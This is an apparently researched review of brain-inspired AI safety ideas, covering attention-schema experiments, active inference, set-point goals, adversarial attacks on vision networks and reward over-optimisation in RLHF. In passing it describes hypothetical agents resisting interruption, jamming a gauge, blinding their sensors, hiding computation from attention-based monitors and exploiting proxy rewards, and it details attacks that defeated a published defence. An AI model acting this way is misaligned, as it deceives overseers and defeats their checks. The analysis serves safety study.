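Graziano's theory starts from a principle of control engineering, that a good controller needs a model of whatever it controls. The brain controls movement with the help of a body schema, a running model of where the limbs are and how they are moving, which is why people can touch their noses with their eyes closed. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) argue that the brain also controls its attention with the help of a model, the attention schema, which describes where attention is now and predicts where it is likely to go. The schema describes attention itself, not the thing attended to. Someone reading in a café has a representation of the book, and the schema adds that attention is on the book and may soon drift to the next table.

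Attention schema theory makes two claims that bear on safety. The first is that a system controls its own attention better if it has a model of that attention. The second is that an agent that can model the attention of others should be better at predicting them and cooperating with them, because what an agent attends to largely determines what it does next. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, add that an agent that learns to predict itself may also become easier for others to predict. They draw on a study by Premakumar and colleagues, who rewarded networks for predicting their own internal activity and found that the networks became simpler and more regular.

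None of this concerns what the agent wants. A good pickpocket has an excellent model of other people's attention.

### Catching a ball

Wilterson and Graziano tested the claim about control with a video game. A ball falls from the top to the bottom of a 10 × 10 pixel grid in ten steps, first diagonally and then straight down, and the agent has to catch it with a paddle three pixels wide. In the agent's view, noise turns each pixel black half the time, except in the paddle's row and inside a 3 × 3 spotlight. The spotlight starts on the ball, and the agent controls it from then on. At each step, the agent gains half a point if the spotlight covers the ball and loses half a point if it doesn't. Catching the ball earns 2 points and missing it loses 2.

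The attention schema was a second grid that showed the position of the spotlight and nothing about the ball. With this grid, a small three-layer network learned to track and catch the ball. When Wilterson and Graziano disabled the schema in a trained agent, its performance fell sharply. An agent that never had the schema learned poorly.

Without the schema, the agent could have looked for the one clean patch in the noise, but it would often have seen more than one candidate. A 3 × 3 patch of pure noise has at most one black pixel about 2% of the time, and the spotlight has 64 possible positions.

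Wilterson and Graziano built the attention schema by hand. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would develop one on its own. They gave their agent an extra black square on a second grid, which it could move independently of the spotlight and use for any purpose. The table shows the average rewards at the original noise level.

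| Agent | Tracking reward (maximum 4) | Catching reward (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to use the spare square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moving at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Same agent, square removed | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained without the square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Square tied to the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent used the square as a source of hints that it could combine with what it saw, rather than as a copy of the spotlight. Piefke and colleagues trained another network to work out the spotlight's position from the square alone, and it was right 61% of the time. Accuracy was still 40% when the square moved at random, partly because the square and the spotlight both move down one row at every step. With the main grid alone, accuracy was 60%, and with both grids it was 81%.

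The agent performed as well with hints as with an exact copy. The hints would be much less useful to an inspector. Even with a trained decoder, an inspector reading the square would be wrong about where the agent's attention was about four times in ten. People may not be able to read a self-model that an agent learns for its own use. In this game, though, the designer could have made the square readable by tying it to the spotlight, without reducing the agent's performance.

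The schema was most useful at intermediate noise. When noise turned every pixel outside the spotlight black, the spotlight was obvious and the agent hardly needed the square. Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each noise level, so exactly how the schema's usefulness varies with noise is uncertain.

Both experiments measured performance, not safety. Safety depends partly on whether better control of attention helps an agent notice what its supervisors need it to notice. The game couldn't test this because the ball is the only thing to notice. An agent that is better at keeping its attention on the ball might also be better at ignoring someone trying to interrupt it.

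### Working in teams

*Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested the social claim with two cooperative games. In GhostRun, several agents with partial views try to stay away from ghosts that move at random, and each agent loses a point for every ghost that the team can see. In MazeCleaners, two agents share a reward for cleaning a maze quickly.

The researchers compared five designs, all with transformer-style attention. One had only attention. Three added a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, before, after or alongside the attention mechanism. The last had an attention schema, a recurrent network that learned to predict the output of attention and could switch off individual attention scores.

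The schema agents earned the highest rewards in both games. In GhostRun, they also did so when the test environment differed from the training one. But Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. They also tested variants in which the off switch acted on the agent's actions or on the output of attention, instead of on the attention scores. These variants did worse, which suggests that the benefit came from controlling attention itself.

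Liu and colleagues measured only reward, which doesn't show that the agents understood one another. An agent can avoid ghosts or clean a corridor without any idea of what its teammate is attending to. The researchers left testing whether the schema can represent the attention of others to future work.

### Reading another network's attention

Farrell and colleagues tested that directly. They adapted a task in which people watch a spotlight move over a picture and judge whether it follows someone's real gaze or the same gaze positions in scrambled order. People can do this better than chance.

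In the network version, a "sender" learned to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. The experimenters recorded its attention scores for each picture and made a scrambled copy of them. They then took a "receiver" that had learned a different sorting task, froze all but its final layers, and trained those layers to tell real attention patterns from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Networks with a schema had also been trained to predict their own attention, a task given 5% of the total weight in training.

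| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the receiver a schema raised accuracy by about 6 points on average, while giving the sender one raised it by about 22. The schema made networks much easier to read, but improved their ability to read others much less. This is the most relevant result for safety in this line of research, because overseers need AI systems to be readable and can build their own tools for reading them.

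A simpler explanation, however, is that scrambling may be easier to spot in a sparse pattern. The schema networks could switch attention scores off, so the patterns they sent were full of zeros, while the other networks sent ordinary scores. Ruling this out would require a sender that can switch scores off but never learns to predict itself. Farrell and colleagues did check whether the schema gave a general advantage, and found that it made no significant difference to how well networks sorted photographs or switched between sorting tasks. Those checks address the extra complexity of the schema networks but not the sparseness of their attention.

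Recognising a scrambled pattern is also very different from predicting behaviour, which the final experiment came closer to testing. Two networks took turns colouring in a picture, each choosing its pixels without access to the other's current choice. They shared a reward that grew with the number of newly coloured pixels and fell steeply with overlap. A pair that coloured 100 new pixels in a turn would receive a reward of 50 with no overlap, but only 18.5 if a single pixel overlapped.

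Over all of training, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91 and pairs without a schema 1.76. Overlap changed less, from 57.8 pixels per picture in pairs without schemas to 54.5 in pairs with two. In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema coloured few pixels and its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema made the network predictable, which let its partner colour more. Another possible explanation is that the partner had more room, because a network that colours very little is easy to avoid even if it is unpredictable.

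If their reading is right, the agent with the schema became the more cautious of the pair, while its partner took advantage of knowing what it would do. That is harmless when the two share a reward. Farrell and colleagues point out that being easy to predict is probably a disadvantage in competition, so developers whose agents bargain or trade against others might have a reason to leave the schema out.

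### A schema inside standard networks

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea from games to ordinary image and language networks. It adds to the transformer a module that compresses the attention scores into a limited set of learned codes, then reconstructs the scores from the codes. The codes serve as the simplified model of attention.

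The module helped most when one network had to do two tasks. One task was to detect whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle, and the other was to detect whether most of them lay in the upper half of the picture. The standard network was right 78.7% of the time, and the best version with the module was right 96.7% of the time. On photographs of diseased eyes, the best version and the standard network were both about 83% accurate, while another version was 76% accurate. Adding the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, raised accuracy on standard tests by between 0.05 and 3.7 percentage points.

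Saxena and colleagues also measured resistance to adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. This is a safety property, but not one of the two that the theory predicts. Against an attack that alters the image in a single step, the module made the network worse on one dataset, better on another, and better on two more only when the alterations were small. It helped on every dataset against an attack that works in many small steps. This combination is strange because the many-step attack is normally stronger. Both attacks follow the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the error. Rounding attention to a fixed set of codes may make those gradients misleading, so some of the apparent resistance could come from a weakened attack.

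A limited set of codes might also be easier to monitor than thousands of separate attention scores. Saxena and colleagues found that the network used a different mix of codes for everyday objects than for house numbers. But they found no significant difference among the eight eye diseases, so an observer could not have told from the codes which disease the network was looking for.

### Preferences in a nine-square world

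In active inference, the mechanism to vary is the preference distribution, which the designer has to specify before the agent can plan. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, examined how the form of this distribution affects behaviour. Their agents start in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid and have to reach the opposite corner in four moves, without knowing at first where each move leads. Six of the 256 possible plans succeed.

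A "hard" preference puts nearly all the probability on the goal square, while a "soft" one spreads it according to distance from the goal, so nearby squares are partly satisfactory. Torresan and colleagues tested each with and without "goal shaping", which marks out a route by giving the agent a separate preference for every step. They trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

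With a marked route, all ten agents with hard preferences succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, while some with soft preferences still failed occasionally after the main period of learning. Without a route, both kinds of agent learned more slowly and did much worse around episode 50, then recovered to a success rate of at least 60% in most episodes. Without the route, agents with soft preferences did very slightly better than those with hard ones.

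The form of the agents' preferences also affected how predictable they were. Agents with a marked route settled on one of the six successful plans and repeated it, so an observer could have predicted every move. The others tried many plans and eventually found all six paths, so their destination was easier to predict than their path. But the agents with a marked route learned less about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the other agents might cope better if a path were blocked, although they did not test this. An observer who had only seen an agent follow its marked route would have little idea what it would do if that route were blocked.

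The agents without a route also unexpectedly favored plans they had rarely tried. This comes from the risk term in expected free energy, which measures how far the predicted outcomes depart from the preferred ones. Suppose the hard preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. An agent certain of landing on a particular wrong square then has a risk of 4.61 nats, while one that considers all nine squares equally likely has a risk of only 1.91 nats, because its flat prediction is closer to the preference.

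Without a marked route, the agent applies the same preference at every step. It can predict with certainty that one plan will reach the goal on the fourth move, but that plan passes through three wrong squares first, so its risk totals 13.9 nats. A plan with completely unknown results has a total risk of 7.6 nats, so the agent rates it as less risky than the plan that reaches the goal.

This counts against the hope that uncertainty will make active inference agents cautious. The assistant in the earlier example could ask a question to resolve its uncertainty, but these agents could only find out what a plan does by carrying it out. That wastes a few moves in a nine-square grid, but an agent in a chemical plant could open a valve just to find out what it does.

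Two other parts of the design limited the damage. Unfamiliar plans had high variational free energy, which counted against them. The agents also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it at that step, instead of following the single most probable plan. Since every successful plan consists of moves down and to the right, the agents usually chose those moves even when a failing plan ranked first. Torresan and colleagues suggest soft preferences as another remedy, but the agents with soft preferences had the larger drop around episode 50.

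The paper also compares soft preferences to a reward that gives frequent feedback, but the experiment did not include a reinforcement learning agent on the same grid, so it can't show which approach is more predictable.

### Goals with a set point

Engineers can give an agent a homeostatic goal, like hunger, by making its reward highest at a set point. Suppose a robot collects food at 2 units per trip and water at 1 unit per trip, and has time for 20 trips. If it earns a point for every unit, it will make all 20 trips for food and bring no water. Now suppose it instead loses

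(food − 10)² + (water − 10)²

points. It will make 5 trips for food and 10 for water, lose nothing, and stop with 5 trips unused.

Squaring each shortfall makes the robot balance its goals. Its first trip for food reduces the loss by 36 points. After three trips, another would reduce it by only 12, while a trip for water would reduce it by 19, so the robot switches to water. Fixed weights would not produce this change of priorities, which Zador wants to copy from animals. The designer still has to decide how bad a missing unit of water is compared with a missing unit of food.

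A set point can also make the robot easier to interrupt. If someone stops it after 15 trips, it loses nothing, while the robot that earns a point per unit loses 10 points and has a reason to resist. This advantage exists only once the robot's needs are met. If someone stops it after its first trip, it is still far from its set point and has a reason to resist too.

The robot also has an incentive to make its supplies more predictable, even when it has enough. With squared losses, the expected loss for each supply is the variance plus the squared distance between the average and the set point. If other people use the storeroom and the amount of food varies around 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the robot loses 9 points on average even though the average is at the set point. It could recover most of them by locking the door. A designer can weaken this incentive by allowing a comfortable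 range. If the robot loses nothing between 7 and 13 units, and outside that range loses the square of the distance to the nearest limit, the expected loss drops to about 1.4 points (assuming a normal distribution). If only risk counted, an active inference agent with a bell-shaped preference around 10 would have no reason to remove all the variation.

Homeostatic goals don't solve the proxy problem, since a robot that jams the gauge at 10 loses nothing, no matter how empty the storeroom is. But they do reduce the incentive to tamper. A robot that earns a point per unit can always gain by pushing the reading higher, while a robot with a set point gains nothing by tampering once the real stores are full. It would still tamper if jamming the gauge took less effort than 15 trips.

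### From toy worlds to capable agents

Small experiments are useful for showing that a mechanism works as its designers describe. When Piefke and colleagues moved the spare square at random, the agent's success rate at catching the ball fell from about 93% to about 50%, which was strong evidence that it relied on the square. Such clean tests are rarely possible in a large network.

The results can depend heavily on how the designer describes the world. In the maze that Wilson and colleagues used, reading the cue increased the agent's empowerment, meaning its control over what it observes next. They note that in the standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so every action leads to a different observation and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has read anything. They designed a smaller maze in which the increase appears, and they set the agent's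 beliefs by hand.

The number of possible plans also matters. Torresan and colleagues' agents had four moves available at each of four steps, so they could score all 256 plans. With 20 steps, there would be about a trillion plans, and an agent would have to search only some of them. Its behaviour would then depend on its search method as well as on the preferences that an inspector can read.

The ball game and the colouring task also offer no way to score well while doing something the designers would object to, so they can't show whether an attention schema makes over-optimisation more or less likely. Nor were Farrell and colleagues' networks rewarded for being hard to read. If developers penalised agents for attending to forbidden things, training would reward any agent whose attention looked innocent while the computation that mattered happened elsewhere in the network. A capable optimiser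 is more likely to find such a solution than a small one.

Researchers could test this in the same toy world by adding an exploit to the colouring task, such as a way to make overlapping pixels count as new ones, and training networks of increasing size with and without a schema. If observers could still tell from a large network's attention that it was about to use the exploit, that would be evidence about safety. If they could tell only with small networks, the readability that Farrell and colleagues found would be of little use for monitoring the systems that most need it.

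## Tests of brain-inspired vision networks

Image recognition is a harder test of brain-inspired designs than the toy games, where nobody was trying to make the agents fail. With image recognition, researchers can search for the inputs that a network handles worst.

Many of these inputs are adversarial examples, like the slightly altered images that Saxena and colleagues used. Mineault and colleagues describe a photograph of a chihuahua that ResNet-50, a standard image network, confidently labels a microwave after a change too small for people to see. This is a failure of predictability, because anyone looking at the two pictures would expect the same label for both, and good results on thousands of ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

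Small changes to an image can have large effects because they add up. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and a common rule lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 levels. Suppose a very simple network rescales the 3,072 values in a small image to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. Random changes of 8 levels mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can shift it by 0.96 by changing every value in the harmful direction.

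Attacks on deep networks usually follow the gradient of the network's error. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in many small steps that increase the error and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack.

Mineault and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why people do better. Some features of an image, such as the shape of an ear, stay informative when the image changes slightly, while others, such as faint textures, predict the label equally well in ordinary photographs but not after small changes. There are many more fragile features than robust ones, so a network trained only for accuracy is likely to use them. Evolution may have selected brains that rely on the robust features, in which case engineers could try to copy those brains.

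### Matching recorded neurons

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of an image network with a fixed model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), the model's filters respond to edges of particular angles and widths, in proportions taken from measurements of real neurons. Half the channels imitate "simple" cells and half imitate "complex" cells, and random noise imitates the variability of neural firing. Training changes only the layers after the V1 model.

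Other researchers leave the network's design alone and add a second training goal, to represent images as an animal's neurons do. If the neurons respond similarly to a cat and a dog but differently to a truck, training penalises the network unless its responses show the same pattern. Mineault and colleagues collected results from both approaches.

| Recordings | Use in the network | Test | Reported gain in accuracy |
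|---|---|---|---|
| 102 neurons, macaque V1 | Fixed front end (VOneNet with ResNet-50) | ImageNet photographs, high-strength PGD | 37.1% |
| 188 neurons, macaque inferior temporal cortex, which responds to objects | Matching representations | Images like those in the recordings, PGD limited to 0.001 | 20.9% |
| About 8,000 neurons, mouse V1 | Matching similarities between images | Small greyscale photographs with random noise | 22.5% |

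These gains are large, but each was measured against a network with no protection. The tests also vary greatly in difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.001 on pixel changes is about a thirtieth of the usual limit of 8 out of 255 levels, and random noise is much easier to withstand than an attack.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the biology. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared a VOneNet whose filters followed the distributions measured in real neurons with one whose filters were spread evenly over the same properties. The evenly spread version was 8.72% less robust, in relative terms, to corruptions such as blur and noise. Matching real neurons therefore helped, but this experiment did not test attacks. Protecting a network against one problem can also make it more vulnerable to another. According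 to the survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for fine detail makes the network more robust to blur but less robust to attackers who know its weights.

Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to test whether matching could work in principle. They used a robust artificial network in place of the brain and trained "student" networks on a simple artificial dataset. With the smallest amount of training data, students that learned only from labels had a robust accuracy of 45%, while students that also matched the robust network's internal responses reached 62%. Adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images, reached 68% without using the robust network's responses. Combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point. In a second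 simulation with photographs, the benefit of matching shrank and then vanished as the researchers added noise to the responses. Real neural recordings are also noisy.

### How much recording would be needed

A model that accurately predicts how neurons respond could supply cleaner responses than the recordings. Mineault and colleagues call such a model a sensory digital twin. They combined results from ten studies to estimate how many hours of recording, made while an animal looks at images, are needed to predict 80% of the predictable variation in neural responses. Their estimates are 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, a later visual area. A single session with current electrodes lasts at most three or four hours, so V4 would require recording over several days.

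These estimates are for predicting the responses of individual neurons, mostly to natural images similar to those in the training set. They don't cover the data needed to make an AI system robust. A digital twin has a core, which all the neurons share, and a separate set of weights for each neuron. Engineers would want to reuse the core, which improves much more slowly with extra data than the weights do. Researchers can pool recordings to train it. In one study, a core trained on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice needed only 16 minutes of data from a new mouse to match a model trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

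The experiments recorded brain responses to ordinary images, so they do not show how a brain responds to adversarial ones. More hours of the same kind of recording might still leave out the most important data. Mineault and colleagues want to record responses to adversarial images directly. As of 2024, they knew of no attempt to train a network to imitate neural data at large scale and then attack it. They conclude that the direct path from neural data to robustness is "rather narrow", but they still hope that understanding the brain will inspire new algorithms.

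### Adding predictive-coding feedback

Engineers can also borrow a process from the brain without using brain recordings. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) added feedback based on predictive coding to two existing image networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Each layer receives a prediction of its activity from the layer above. It then revises its activity over several steps, combining the input from below, the prediction from above, its previous activity and a correction that reduces the prediction error. Choksi and colleagues trained the feedback connections to reconstruct clean photographs and left the original networks unchanged.

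With their default settings, the input from below has a weight of 0.8, while the prediction and the previous activity have weights of 0.1 each. Suppose noise raises a unit's activity from 0.5 to 1, the layer above correctly predicts 0.5, and the error correction is left out. The first update lowers the activity to 0.95, and further updates lower it only to about 0.94 if the input and prediction stay the same. Feedback at this strength has only a small direct effect, so any large improvement has to come from the error correction or from changes across many layers.

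The feedback helped both networks recognise photographs with random noise better over successive steps, and their internal responses moved closer to those for the clean versions. On a benchmark of 19 kinds of corruption, the default settings helped with several kinds of noise, but the overall score improved only after the researchers tuned the settings.

For the adversarial test, Choksi and colleagues chose 1,000 photographs that each network classified correctly at every step, and measured how often an attacker could make the network give a chosen wrong label. On average, running the feedback made attacks succeed less often, although the trend reversed for some sizes of change to the image. The improvement also appeared in a smaller test on 100 images with an attack that uses only the network's decisions, which suggests that feedback does more than make the network's gradients harder to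 follow. Choksi and colleagues describe their networks as far from the best defences available at the time.

Choksi and colleagues also re-examined an earlier predictive-coding network by Wen and colleagues, which had seemed to recognise objects much better than the same network without feedback. They found that the apparent benefit of feedback came largely from a poorly tuned comparison. The version without feedback had scored about 60%. Adjusting its training raised this to 70%, and a small change in design raised it to an average of 72%, which matched the network with feedback.

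### Imitating eye movements

Human eyes are never completely still, and they see sharply only near the centre of gaze. The brain therefore receives a stream of shifted and blurred views of an object, while an image network usually receives one sharp picture. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) suggested that this difference helps explain why people are robust. Their network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random shifts, noise and small changes in contrast and colour.

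The second part of the defence is less closely based on the eye. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on a network's final answer barely affects its earlier layers. When the output changes from "dog" to "car", most of the internal layers still contain the features of a dog. They therefore had many layers make their own classifications and combined them with a rule called CrossMax. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses something like the third-highest score for each class. If an attack raises the "car" score in one of five layers, the third-highest "car" score still comes from a layer the attack has not changed.

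They tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the usual limit of 8 levels. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The best version without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record of 74%, and 48% on CIFAR-100, above the record of 43%. The CIFAR-10 result came from only 128 images, so its standard error is about 4 points. With some adversarial training, the reported figures rose to 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100.

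When an attacker changed an image to raise the network's score for a class, the changes often looked like that class to people, which seemed to support the results above. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network whose adversarial examples typically make sense to people will also be robust.

### How the defence failed

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that much of the defence's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. This happens when the gradients that an attack follows do not lead it to the adversarial examples that exist nearby. In this defence, random changes to the image made the gradients erratic, and CrossMax made them misleading.

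To check the attack, the researchers retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within reach. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find an adversarial example was weak evidence that none existed.

They then built a stronger attack from known techniques. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, found adversarial images for that easier network, and used them against the original. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of each image. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images as they strengthened the attack.

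| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Using images found without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different error measure | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Counting an image as safe only if it also survived a separately developed attack brought the figures down to 10.9% and 13.6%.

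The critics also made a serious mistake. They first reported that the defence's robust accuracy was near zero, but their attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the 8-level limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change could reach 160 levels, enough for anyone to see. Fort (2025) explained how he had found the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, and Zhang and his co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged it. The figures in the table come from the corrected report, whose PGD attack saved its images so that a separate program could check them.

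Fort reported that a stronger version of the defence had a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 against a correctly limited attack, though he called this result preliminary. He also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of categories, most people agreed with the network that it was a road. The network's answer is not surprising if people see a road too. But the demonstration was informal and used two images, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their adversarial images made sense to people.

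This case counts against using human-like behaviour as evidence of robustness. The network's adversarial examples often looked meaningful, its design had a plausible biological rationale, and it passed the standard tests, but an attack designed specifically for it removed most of its protection. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) reports that an earlier defence that combined several transformed versions of an image had failed in much the same way. A supervisor who trusted the first results would have been worse off than one who knew the network was fragile.

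### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is still the most effective defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 networks from RobustBench, the main public ranking. The most robust score 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, compared with about 11% and 14% for the eye-movement defence under the stronger attack. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 levels, the best robust accuracy is 62.1%. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

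The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues attacked only the version Fort and Lakshminarayanan released. They could not test the larger models that combined the defence with adversarial training, so the claims of 78% and 51% are neither confirmed nor refuted. For VOneNet and the networks trained on neural recordings, the main problem is that most studies compared them only with unprotected networks.

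Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best unprotected network, and on CIFAR-100 the gap is about 21 points. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust networks for these small images took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.5, and still did worse than people. A robust accuracy of 75% also gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each image has an independent 25% chance of being vulnerable, an attacker with ten images has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works.

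Even perfect robustness to small pixel changes would not make a network see as people do. The network's answer would stay the same, but it might be one that no person would give. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, makes this distinction. Such robustness also doesn't cover unfamiliar scenes, such as a child running into a snowy street beside a broken traffic light, which differ from the training images by far more than a few levels per pixel.

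### Seeing correctly and wanting the right thing

Robust perception would still make an agent safer. A household robot has to recognise a raised hand to obey the signal to stop, and a supervisor can predict its actions more easily if the robot doesn't mistake a dog for a microwave. Robustness also matters when a network supplies the proxy reward. An agent that searches for high-scoring images is in effect attacking the network that scores them. A more robust network would leave the agent fewer ways to raise its score through tiny, meaningless changes to the images. Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax partly with Goodhart's law in mind.

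More robust vision would not correct a badly chosen goal. When the cleaning robot covers its lens, the whole image turns black, and even a perfectly robust dirt detector will correctly find no visible dirt in it. Better vision could even help the robot find the lens cap it uses to block its view. Nor would better vision make an agent stop if it already recognises a person's signal to stop but has no reason to obey it.

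## Tests of limited optimisation in language models

Developers have limited the optimisation of language models for years, though usually without reference to brains. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, so training can raise it while the answers get worse. To prevent this, many developers penalise the model for moving away from how it behaved before this training.

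### The same formula

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the usual penalty. Training maximises

expected reward − λ × KL(p‖p0),

where p0 is the pretrained model and p is the model in training. This is the bounded-choice objective with λ in place of 1/β, so a small λ means a weak limit. The best policy again multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. They also relate it to active inference.

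Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, so a model asked for a bedtime story would produce the same one every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would be a problem even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, so developers have a reason apart from safety to use the penalty.

A pretrained model used as the base policy gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so it never rules out an exploit completely. It has also learned from offensive and dishonest writing. Developers therefore usually train it on examples of good answers first, then measure the penalty relative to the resulting model. For faults that a program can recognise, such as swear words, Korbak and colleagues describe a stricter method that sets the probability of the offending texts to zero and keeps the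 relative probabilities of the others unchanged. This method requires developers to know in advance what to forbid.

### Over-optimisation curves

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know what people really want, and asking them thousands of times is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

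At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the best-of-n results fit the formula

gold score = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy and the starting model scores zero. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. A developer who goes to four times the KL divergence of the peak therefore loses the whole improvement. The formula for reinforcement learning has b log d in place of bd, and there the improvement disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

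Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Over-optimisation was therefore predictable in their experiments. But a developer needs gold scores to fit the formula, and in real training these come only from people.

Best-of-n sampling also gives the same guarantee as a quantiliser, since no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the starting model. The gold score still fell, as the guarantee limits how common bad answers can become but doesn't ensure that further selection improves the answers.

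Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping the training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the model changes at each step, and this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, for reasons they couldn't explain.

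*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that, in practice, explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. Stopping early is still useful, but this finding means that the penalty controls how far training changes a model without steering it towards better answers.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues explain that a model can change in ways that increase KL divergence but affect neither score. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose for another.

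The larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. The model with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

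### How far the data allow a model to go

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons were harder to over-optimise, but they had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K nats, the achievable improvement grows roughly as the smaller of the square root of K and the square root of log M.

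The K part comes from the base policy. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy within K nats of one that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). The log M part comes from the data. M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from that curve exceeds the average by only about σ√(2 log 2M). Beyond that point, the developer is optimising against a proxy that provides no further information.

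The safe budget therefore grows very slowly as data is added. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8, which doubles the safe KL divergence and raises the achievable improvement by about 41%. A developer who made the budget proportional to the amount of data would soon over-optimise.

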